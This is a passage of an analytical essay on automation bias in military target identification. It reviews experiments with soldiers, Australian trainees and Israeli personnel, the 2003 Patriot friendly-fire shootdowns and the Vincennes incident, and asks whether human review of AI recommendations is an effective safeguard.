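The soldiers adjusted to the aid's bias, but by less than the bias justified, which psychologists call "sluggish beta". They also found more figures with the aid, especially at night, and were better at telling friend from foe among highlighted figures than among the rest. The published abstract describes the aid as less than perfectly reliable but gives no error rate, and it does not compare soldiers by training or experience.

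Reiner and colleagues suggest telling operators about an aid's known bias. If operators fully adjusted for it, they should be right more often overall. But in the example above, the 40 highlighted friendly figures would be in more danger, because the soldier would expect them to be hostile.

### False alarms and missed targets

An aid can fail by marking something that isn't a target or by leaving a real target unmarked. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) compared these errors for the US Army, which was considering displays that lay digital symbols over a soldier's view. They recruited 140 students and online workers rather than soldiers because they thought the task needed no military training.

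Participants searched pictures of grassland with trees and buildings and clicked on every tank they could find. The aid displayed tank icons above some of the objects. Its errors were all misses (tanks without icons) for one group and all false alarms (houses with icons) for the other. Each participant used six versions of the aid, which were right 25%, 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% and 100% of the time.

Performance fell as the aid became less reliable, and false alarms lowered it more than misses did. Unreliable icons also did more harm when they marked distant objects. Monfort and colleagues had expected misses to be less harmful, because a person who sees no icon can search as if there were no aid. They cite an earlier study in which people did better with a system that missed 70% of targets than with no aid. A false icon draws the eye to the wrong place, and a person who sees many of them may start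 to ignore the correct ones.

The two groups had somewhat different tasks, however. With the least reliable aid, the miss group had 36 tanks to find, 9 of them marked, while the false-alarm group had only 9 tanks to find, among 27 houses with icons. Some of the difference between the groups may come from the pictures rather than the kind of error.

Participants' trust and sense of workload changed less than their performance. Monfort and colleagues infer that soldiers might not notice how much a poor aid affects them. If so, asking operators whether they trust a system is an unreliable way to find out whether it misleads them.

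Trust was the main outcome in a US Army study, *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022). In an Army flight simulator, 22 professional drone operators used a fictional system that alerted them to possible targets, and they had to check whether each target was really there. One version of the system was 90% accurate and the other 70%, and the errors were false alarms.

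The researchers tried to create a clear difference in trust between the two versions, for use in later experiments, but failed. The most tired operators trusted the accurate version more, and the inaccurate one less, than their better-rested colleagues did. This is weak evidence about fatigue, because dividing 22 people by two versions and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four in each group. The results also don't show how many false targets the operators accepted or whether experienced operators accepted fewer.

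Wilson and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which a robot's performance affected users' trust more than their expertise or previous experience did. They also note that some skilled Army operators of the Shadow drone land it by hand, although its automatic landing is highly reliable and manual landing involves a long checklist and more room for human error.

### Threat estimates for distant figures

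In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested an aid that estimated whether a person was an enemy. They recruited 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed data from 29, whose average age was just under 24. In virtual reality, a figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to decide whether the pattern was friendly or hostile. The soldiers also watched nearby windows for a civilian and earned points for good performance.

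The figure always had a box around it. In two of the three conditions, the soldier also saw an estimate of the threat, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. The estimate was uncertain at first and became more accurate as the figure came closer.

The threat estimates made little difference to the overall error rate, but they changed the kind of mistake soldiers made about distant figures. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for figures whose camouflage was entirely friendly or entirely hostile.

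| Display | "Enemy" answers wrong, 50 m | "Enemy" answers wrong, 75 m | "Friendly" answers wrong, 75 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 10% | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 5% | 33% | 37% |

With only the box, the soldiers were cautious about calling anyone an enemy and were usually right when they did. With a threat estimate, they lost that caution about distant figures, and a third or more of those they called enemies were friendly. Their "friendly" answers became no more accurate. The true increase in errors could be small, though, because the plausible error rate for distant "enemy" answers ranges from 6% to 34% with the box alone and from 20% to 47% with the dots.

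Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trust the machine more when a target is hard to see. This trust may have been more harmful because of how quickly the soldiers answered. They took 3.3 seconds on average, so they may often have acted on the estimate while the figure was still far away and the estimate was least accurate.

The researchers attribute the soldiers' original caution to military training, which teaches them to avoid shooting their own side. If that is right, the aid weakened a protective habit when soldiers could least rely on their eyes. But the researchers had no civilian group to test this explanation against, and they did not compare soldiers by length of service.

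### Australian trainees deciding whether to shoot

An aid that labels people and objects might also affect whether a soldier fires. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes a pessimistic view in which soldiers take less care because they can blame the machine for mistakes. Optimists expect such aids to reduce the errors soldiers make when they are rushed and have little information.

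*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment that tested whether labels change the decision at all. The participants were 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away and watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds. In every clip, a person approached and produced either a weapon or a harmless object (a camera in one set of clips, a phone in the other). The right decision was to shoot anyone who produced a weapon and nobody else.

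A third of the clips had correct labels, a third had wrong ones and a third had none. The first 54 trainees saw clear footage. When the labels had no effect on them, the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for the remaining 27, expecting that people who could see less would rely on the labels more.

| Label | Right decisions, clear footage | Right decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
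| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The article attributes the figures to the camera clips alone, but they match its totals for both sets together. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that labels neither help nor harm in simple situations where people trust what they see.

The experiment can rule out a large effect but not a modest one. There were about 216 decisions for each type of label with clear footage and 108 with blurred footage, so the margin of error for the difference between two types is at least 8 percentage points for clear footage and 12 for blurred. The German dermatologists did 7 points worse with wrong advice, and a drop of that size could easily have gone unnoticed here.

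The trainees also had good reason to ignore the labels, because half the labels were wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the system after its first mistake. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier research in which trust fell when a machine made an error on a target that people found easy, and these clips were designed to be straightforward. A system that was right nine times out of ten might influence the same people more. The Australian researchers suggest using labels that are right 80% of the time in future experiments.

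The trainees' impressions differed from their results. With blurred footage, 45.2% said that a wrong label had negatively affected their decision, compared with 34.2% with clear footage. They may have meant that the label confused them without changing what they did. The trainees didn't record a judgement before the label appeared, so the researchers could not count how often it changed someone's mind.

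Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues seem to be mistaken in concluding that the trainees hesitated to shoot. They base this on decisions made with clear footage, where trainees were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% when they should have shot. But the estimates from their statistical model show the opposite pattern. For a person in military clothing with a wrong label, the model estimates that trainees made the right decision 94% of the time if the person had a rifle and 32% if the person had the camera. Most of them therefore shot the person with the camera, which had an unusual shape.

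The two sets of figures are consistent if the first describes the decisions that trainees actually made. In that case, trainees were right in 96.1% of their decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot, so nearly a third of their shots hit someone unarmed. A machine that reliably recognised the camera could have prevented many of these mistakes, but the trainees apparently made little use of the correct labels, probably because of the same confidence in their own eyes that protected them from wrong ones.

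The experiment doesn't show whether experience would have helped. Only 4 of the 81 trainees had been in combat and 10 had operated a remote weapon, and the researchers did not report results by experience.

### Israeli personnel judging strike recommendations

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the largest experiments on approving strikes. The researchers built a replica of a real decision-support system for military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants read a strike scenario, with intelligence from either the AI system or human officers, and decided whether to approve the attack. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*,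 the researchers wanted to know which source people would defer to more.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study in which participants deferred more to humans than to AI. They approved fewer strikes when the information came from the AI, particularly when the strike was likely to harm many civilians. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

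The finding agrees with a survey of American service members reported in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. They doubted the merits of working with AI-enhanced weapons in a possible war against a rival of similar strength. Their trust depended on the machine's technical features, how effective they thought it was, and how it was regulated.

Participants' reluctance to approve a strike does not show that they would catch an error. Neither the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions a wrong recommendation, such as one that identified a civilian as a fighter. The reported results compare approval rates for two sources, not how often participants made the right decision.

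Suppose officers receive 100 recommendations, 10 of which misidentify the target. They don't notice which ones are wrong, so they approve correct and mistaken recommendations at the same rate: 80% when the source is human and 60% when it is an AI. Switching from the human source to the AI reduces mistaken strikes from 8 to 6 and correct strikes from 72 to 54. The officers are clearly averse to the AI and fewer people die by mistake, but one in ten approved strikes still hits the wrong target, the same share as with the human source.

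The effect of fuller information is also hard to interpret. In the abstract, which Schneier quotes, the researchers say it promotes "more thoughtful evaluations". It may have given participants real grounds to judge a recommendation, or it may only have reassured them. If it affects officers as explanations affected the lay people tested by Xu and colleagues, it would restore their approval of bad recommendations as well as good ones.

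The limited evidence available shows no sign that rank or combat experience mattered. A reader commenting on Schneier's post listed the personal traits that the article linked to higher approval: a desire for revenge, being male and holding conservative views. People who knew more about technology differed in how certain they felt. The reader's list doesn't include rank or combat experience, but this doesn't show that the researchers tested them and found no effect.

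### How officers can be reluctant and still rubber-stamp

Israeli officers who used an AI system in the war in Gaza have described little reluctance to rely on it. The Outside the Beltway article *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas* quotes testimony that six intelligence officers gave to the journalist Yuval Abraham for *+972 Magazine* in 2024. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Another had more faith in a statistical system than in a grieving soldier.

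Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, makes the broader accusation that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate decisions, each legally defensible. The Israeli military replies, in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, that trained people make the targeting decisions. That reply is compatible with the testimony, because a person can make the final decision on each target after looking at it for only 20 seconds.

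The six officers may not be typical, and they described their own work from memory. Even if their account is accurate, it does not contradict *Black Box Warfare*, because aversion in that study is relative. An officer who approves 95% of the strikes recommended by colleagues and 90% of those recommended by an AI is averse to the AI, but still approves nearly all of its recommendations.

The two situations also differ in how much time people have. Someone reading a few scenarios for a study can think about each one and loses nothing by refusing. An officer who distrusts the machine can act on that distrust only if there is time to check. In a hypothetical comparison by Shereshevsky, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. Checking one day's list would take an officer more than a working week at an hour per target, or about 17 minutes at 20 seconds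 per target. According to a Washington Post report cited by Georgia Tech (2026), AI helped the US military strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran.

The difference between identifying a target and approving a strike probably matters too. Officers who cannot check whether a target is really an enemy still have a reason to refuse a strike if it is likely to kill too many civilians. The participants in *Black Box Warfare* were most reluctant to follow the AI in these cases. If the expected harm to civilians is low, even an officer who carefully weighs the legal and moral grounds for a strike may see no reason to object, and may accept a wrong identification without scrutiny.

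Officers also cannot reject or correct options they never see. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, describes a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights one building out of many on the screen. The commander may doubt and refuse the recommendation, but the system has already narrowed the options to consider. An experiment that presents one target at a time and counts approvals would not detect this influence.

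## How far the clinical results apply to soldiers

The break-even accuracy calculation applies as much to a soldier checking a machine's target identification as to a dermatologist checking a program's diagnosis. The percentages from the clinical studies are harder to apply to soldiers, because the participants could see the lesion themselves and no enemy was trying to deceive them.

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, warns that findings from civilian studies may not hold in combat, where soldiers are exhausted, in danger and often cut off from each other. He wants the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres that vary fatigue, stress and pace. Without such experiments, we can only compare the clinic with combat one condition at a time.

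### What changes outside the clinic

The difference in speed between diagnosis and combat matters less than how much a person can check in the time available. Experts in the Vienna diagnosis game took under four seconds per image on average, while a Patriot missile crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had about a minute. But a dermatologist looks directly at the lesion, so even a glance provides evidence that does not come from the program. An air-defence operator may see only a symbol on a screen. If the machine has misclassified the target, the symbol is wrong too, and looking at it for longer won't reveal the error.

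A dermatologist who is unsure can take a biopsy or photograph the mole again in three months. A soldier can sometimes wait too, but waiting may be fatal if the system has correctly labeled an object as an approaching missile. A crew may therefore have good reason to act on a label it considers only fairly likely to be true.

AI advice is also wrong less often in military use than in most of the experiments, where between a sixth and a half of it was wrong. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in Kahn and colleagues' study of West Point cadets, reported that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Soldiers who have seen hundreds of correct labels may be less prepared for a wrong one than the participants in the experiments were.

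But even when a machine seldom errs, a large share of its alarms can be false. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared the roughly 41,000 flights by American and allied aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with the nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot batteries engaged. Suppose a system correctly labels all nine missiles but mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would mislabel about four flights, so nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong. Operators who knew only that the system was right about 99.99% of friendly flights would trust those labels far too much.

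An enemy can also cause errors on purpose, and how well experience protects soldiers would depend on the method. If a paint pattern fools only the software, a trained person can still recognise the vehicle. This resembles the altered predictions in Vienna, which were for lesions that clinicians could often diagnose. A convincing inflatable tank fools the person as well. The nearest clinical equivalent is the set of images that five networks all misclassified, because very experienced dermatologists also got most of them wrong.

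One fault can reach many operators. Suppose two reviewers each accept 20% of wrong labels. If they judge independently, both will accept the same wrong label only 4% of the time. If the second reviewer sees only the track the first passed on, the figure may stay close to 20%. Asking a second person to settle disagreements worked well in the skin cancer data because that person could look at the image afresh.

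Soldiers also get less proof than clinicians of who was right. When the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew reported 25 minutes later that they had destroyed an F-14 fighter, and the regional command passed on the kill as confirmed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the first public account described the aircraft as diving outside its normal air corridor. Investigators, who had the ship's data recordings and a missing airliner as evidence, later established that it had been climbing inside the corridor. A unit that strikes a distant building may have no such evidence.

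Finally, a dermatologist is largely free to decide how much to trust a program, while a soldier works under orders. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two air-defence systems that can identify targets and fire automatically, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, whereas the Navy assigned several sailors to identify each radar track and taught them that the equipment could fail. An operator's behaviour may therefore depend more on these rules than on years of service.

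Fear of blame may have the same effect. Hay suggests that commanders who wrongly overrule a machine may look reckless, while those who follow it can say they used the best tool available.

### Three meanings of training

Researchers and officials use "training" to mean at least three things, and a person can have a lot of one and little of another. The first is recognition skill, the ability to identify the target without help. The second is knowledge of the system, which means knowing when a particular machine fails and what it will do after each command. The third is general military education, which covers the rest of what an officer or soldier learns, such as discipline, tactics and the rules for using force.

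The table shows how the main studies dealt with each, with general medical education as the clinical counterpart. "Compared" means the researchers used existing differences between people, and "assigned" means they created the difference themselves.

| Study | Recognition skill | Knowledge of the system | General professional education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues | Compared dermoscopy experience | Not varied | Not varied separately |
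| Küper and colleagues | Compared years in dermatology | Not varied | Not varied |
| Xu and colleagues | Compared knowledge of skin disease | Not varied | Compared students with physicians |
| Schulz and colleagues | Not varied | Assigned claims about accuracy | Not varied |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Compared practice scores | Assigned descriptions of testing; compared general knowledge of AI | Not varied |
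| Kahn and colleagues | Compared practice scores | Assigned descriptions of testing; compared general knowledge of AI | Compared cadets with the public |

None of these researchers taught participants how a particular system fails and then measured whether this helped them catch more of its errors. The claims and descriptions they assigned were a sentence or two about reliability, unrelated to how often the advice was right. General knowledge of AI is a poor substitute for learning how a particular system fails, because someone can understand neural networks and still not know that a certain radar misidentifies descending jets as missiles.

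The studies of serving soldiers and Australian trainees fill none of these gaps, because they did not compare people by training. The clinical evidence is mostly about recognition skill, and the cadet result is mostly about general military education, mixed with the other differences between cadets and the public. The Patriot accidents suggest that knowledge of the system can matter more than recognition skill or general military education.

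### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and guides its own missiles to intercept them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's report of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was heading straight for them. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and the descending Tornado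 met them.

The crew's main check was to send a coded radio signal, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. They received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq.

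The lack of an IFF reply must have looked like confirmation to the crew, but Patriot already used it as one of its reasons for classifying an object as a hostile missile, so they were counting the same evidence twice. Other units might have known about the Tornado, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

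If the Patriot crew had waited to fire, the Tornado would probably have survived. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The British summary describes the crew as fully trained but does not give their years of service. According to the summary, their training had focused on recognising generic threats and neglected false alarms and the threats specific to Iraq. The Army explained in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that Patriot officers had trained mainly to fight ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had faded. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who led the service's later work on operator vigilance, writes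 in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army reduced both the experience of its crews and how much they trained.

Unlike clinicians in a reader study, the crew had no image of the aircraft and made no first judgement, so they had no right answer to abandon. Practice at recognising wings and tails would not have helped them. They might have held fire if they had known how broad the software's criteria were and how often IFF failed. The Defense Science Board notes that IFF had already performed badly in many exercises.

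The second jet was an American F/A-18, which a Patriot missile hit on 2 April. By then commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before anything fired. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only for them to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to find, and it hit the F/A-18 instead.

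A Washington Post article reprinted by the AI Incident Database gives a slightly different version, based on a US Central Command summary. In this version, a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and the headquarters then designated its path as a missile track. In both accounts, one post passed the wrong identification to another, and no one corrected it. The officer misjudged how the machine would respond to an order, which neither skill at identifying aircraft nor general military education would have taught him.

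The inquiries disagreed about how much to blame the people involved:

- US Central Command attributed the loss of the Tornado to its faulty IFF equipment. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), investigators found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.
- The British board listed eight contributing factors, including the software's criteria, the Army's firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and the Tornado's own equipment.
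- The Defense Science Board blamed unreliable IFF, poor sharing of information between units, and a largely automatic way of operating designed for heavy missile attacks. It recommended giving operators more control.
- An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had taught them.

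Hawley counts two hits on friendly aircraft among Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18%. This is coincidentally close to the share of wrong advice in the German dermatology study. The 18% leaves out any false labels that crews rejected, so it doesn't measure how well crews caught errors. Still, both accidents fit Hawley's view that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

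The Army later added more supervision of firing decisions and taught crews how to question Patriot's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially in situations the operators had not rehearsed, and that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

### The *Vincennes*: correct data and a wrong belief

The *Vincennes* is the standard example of people ignoring a machine that was right. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed that the Iranian aircraft was climbing steadily and sending an IFF code of a kind that both civilian and military aircraft use. The cadet study and the Georgetown report both state that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, but the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), does not support this.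 Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, wrote in his review of the inquiry that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a human decision.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. An operator checked the aircraft's IFF signal and saw a code associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators think he had left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14. Only one officer in the control room challenged the identification, suggesting it might be a commercial flight.

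Another operator then began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit what they already believe. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking them. The captain had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes, and had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats, when he fired on it and killed about 290 people.

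Experience did not prevent the mistake. The adviser was a highly qualified officer who could have seen the true altitude by glancing at the screen in front of him, but he trusted colleagues he knew to be reliable. Inexperience also contributed, because an officer with only on-the-job training had taken over the post that should have provided a second check.

It is uncertain whether better use of Aegis would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Crowe doubted that the errors were decisive, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield during a battle and had not answered any warnings.

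The Patriot crews needed to doubt their system's label, while the *Vincennes* crew needed to believe the numbers on their screens. Teaching soldiers to trust machines less would have helped the Patriot crews and perhaps done harm on the *Vincennes*. Teaching both to check an identification against evidence not used to make it would have been more useful. The adviser could have done this in a second, but the isolated Patriot battery had almost no other evidence to use.

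Distrust of equipment does not necessarily make people more cautious about firing, either. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns sailors about faulty IFF, then tells them to assume an aircraft is hostile if it gives no correct reply and time is short.

A larger team can also miss the error. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American jets and hit one of them. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the Navy's investigators, who concluded that the captain had a poor understanding of the situation and that his team could not help him regain a good one.

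### Predictions for a novice, a trained operator and an expert analyst

If a novice can see the target and makes a first judgement before receiving a label from a system that is usually right, the label will probably make the novice more accurate on average. When the label is wrong, however, the novice will probably give up between a fifth and a third of their right answers, as lay people did with moles and young members of the public did with aircraft. The share could exceed half if the novice has to rely on memory, as in the simulated drone strikes. The comparison with soldiers is weakest on motivation, because most of the people studied were answering surveys. A recruit who expects to live with the consequences may defend a first judgement more firmly, or may be more afraid to contradict the system.

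A trained operator who can see the target should abandon fewer correct answers than a novice when the system is wrong, perhaps 10% to 15%. That range comes from the cadets, the German dermatologists and the Vienna raters, whose training differed widely. If the operator sees only the system's own symbol and has learned to fire quickly, training may give little advantage over a novice. The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained. But accident investigations cover only failures, so they can't show how often trained crews reject false labels.

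An expert analyst with time and several sources of information will probably do best when a label is wrong, rejecting obvious errors and judging the rest correctly more often than the others. As with experienced clinicians, part of this advantage will come from a general reluctance to take advice, so the analyst may gain little when the system is right. Good decoys will probably remove much of the expert's advantage.

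Of the three predictions, the one for analysts has the weakest evidence. That evidence comes almost entirely from dermatologists, and very few experts took part in the Vienna test of altered predictions. Experienced dermatologists have also seen many biopsy results, while an analyst may have spent years making identifications that nobody confirmed.

### Whether human review is a real safeguard

Many governments and armed forces rely on a person to approve each use of force. On one reading of the evidence, this is a weak safeguard because the machine's advice sways the person who is supposed to check it. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the mere presence of a human creates a false sense of security. Hawley observes that officials often consider a system under human control if someone is sitting at the console.

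A weak safeguard can increase the harm if it encourages commanders to use a system more. Suppose a system recommends 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the errors, leaving five wrong strikes. If the review reassures the commander enough to use the system for 300 recommendations of the same quality, there will be 15 wrong strikes, more than the 10 that the first 100 recommendations would have caused without review.

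*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concludes that governments should fix the machine first. The group argues that unreliable behaviour and vulnerability to deception are design problems that operators can do little about once a system is in use. It wants independent certification before the military awards a contract. The Tornado case supports the group's position, since narrower criteria in the software might have prevented the wrong label.

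The evidence can also be read as showing that training and an independent first judgement can make human review of AI advice effective. Kahn herself points out that armed forces control their users far more closely than companies do, through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. Hawley recommends practice on difficult cases so that crews learn when to trust the system. It is encouraging that the cadets resisted wrong advice and, to a lesser degree, that Shereshevsky and his colleagues found Israeli personnel reluctant to follow an AI.

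Accounts of real use are also disputed. Kahn and colleagues write in the cadet study that early reports that Israeli officers spent only seconds checking AI-recommended targets in Gaza were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, careful reviewers would not have solved the problem, because the standard they applied already allowed many errors.

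The more hopeful reading seems right only when reviewers have evidence that does not come from the system, enough time to examine it, and permission to refuse. A dermatologist has all three, so can use their skill and benefit from recording a first judgement. The crew in the Tornado incident had a minute and the authority to hold fire, but because they had almost no independent evidence, asking them to commit to a judgement before seeing the label would have been pointless.

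More human control is not always safer. Kahn notes that the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during launches from aircraft carriers because the computer flies the launch more safely. The same may be true of defence against a large missile attack, where Hawley expects that operators who insisted on checking each target could not keep up.

### What the international texts ask for

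Two international texts mention automation bias. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a non-binding statement that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its capabilities and limitations, can make judgements suited to the context, and are less prone to automation bias.

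The other text comes from United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under the provisional version from May 2025, states are to take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Kahn wrote in November 2025 that the draft referred to the problem, so by then the problem had become an accepted part of the negotiations.

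The declaration mainly calls for teaching operators about the system, which is the kind of training researchers have tested least. Neither passage specifies how a state should show that its training works. A government could give operators a lecture on the system's limits and claim to have complied, but trainee family doctors who were told about a tool's accuracy relied on it just as much as before. A better test would be to insert wrong labels into realistic exercises and count how many the operators catch and how many correct labels they reject.
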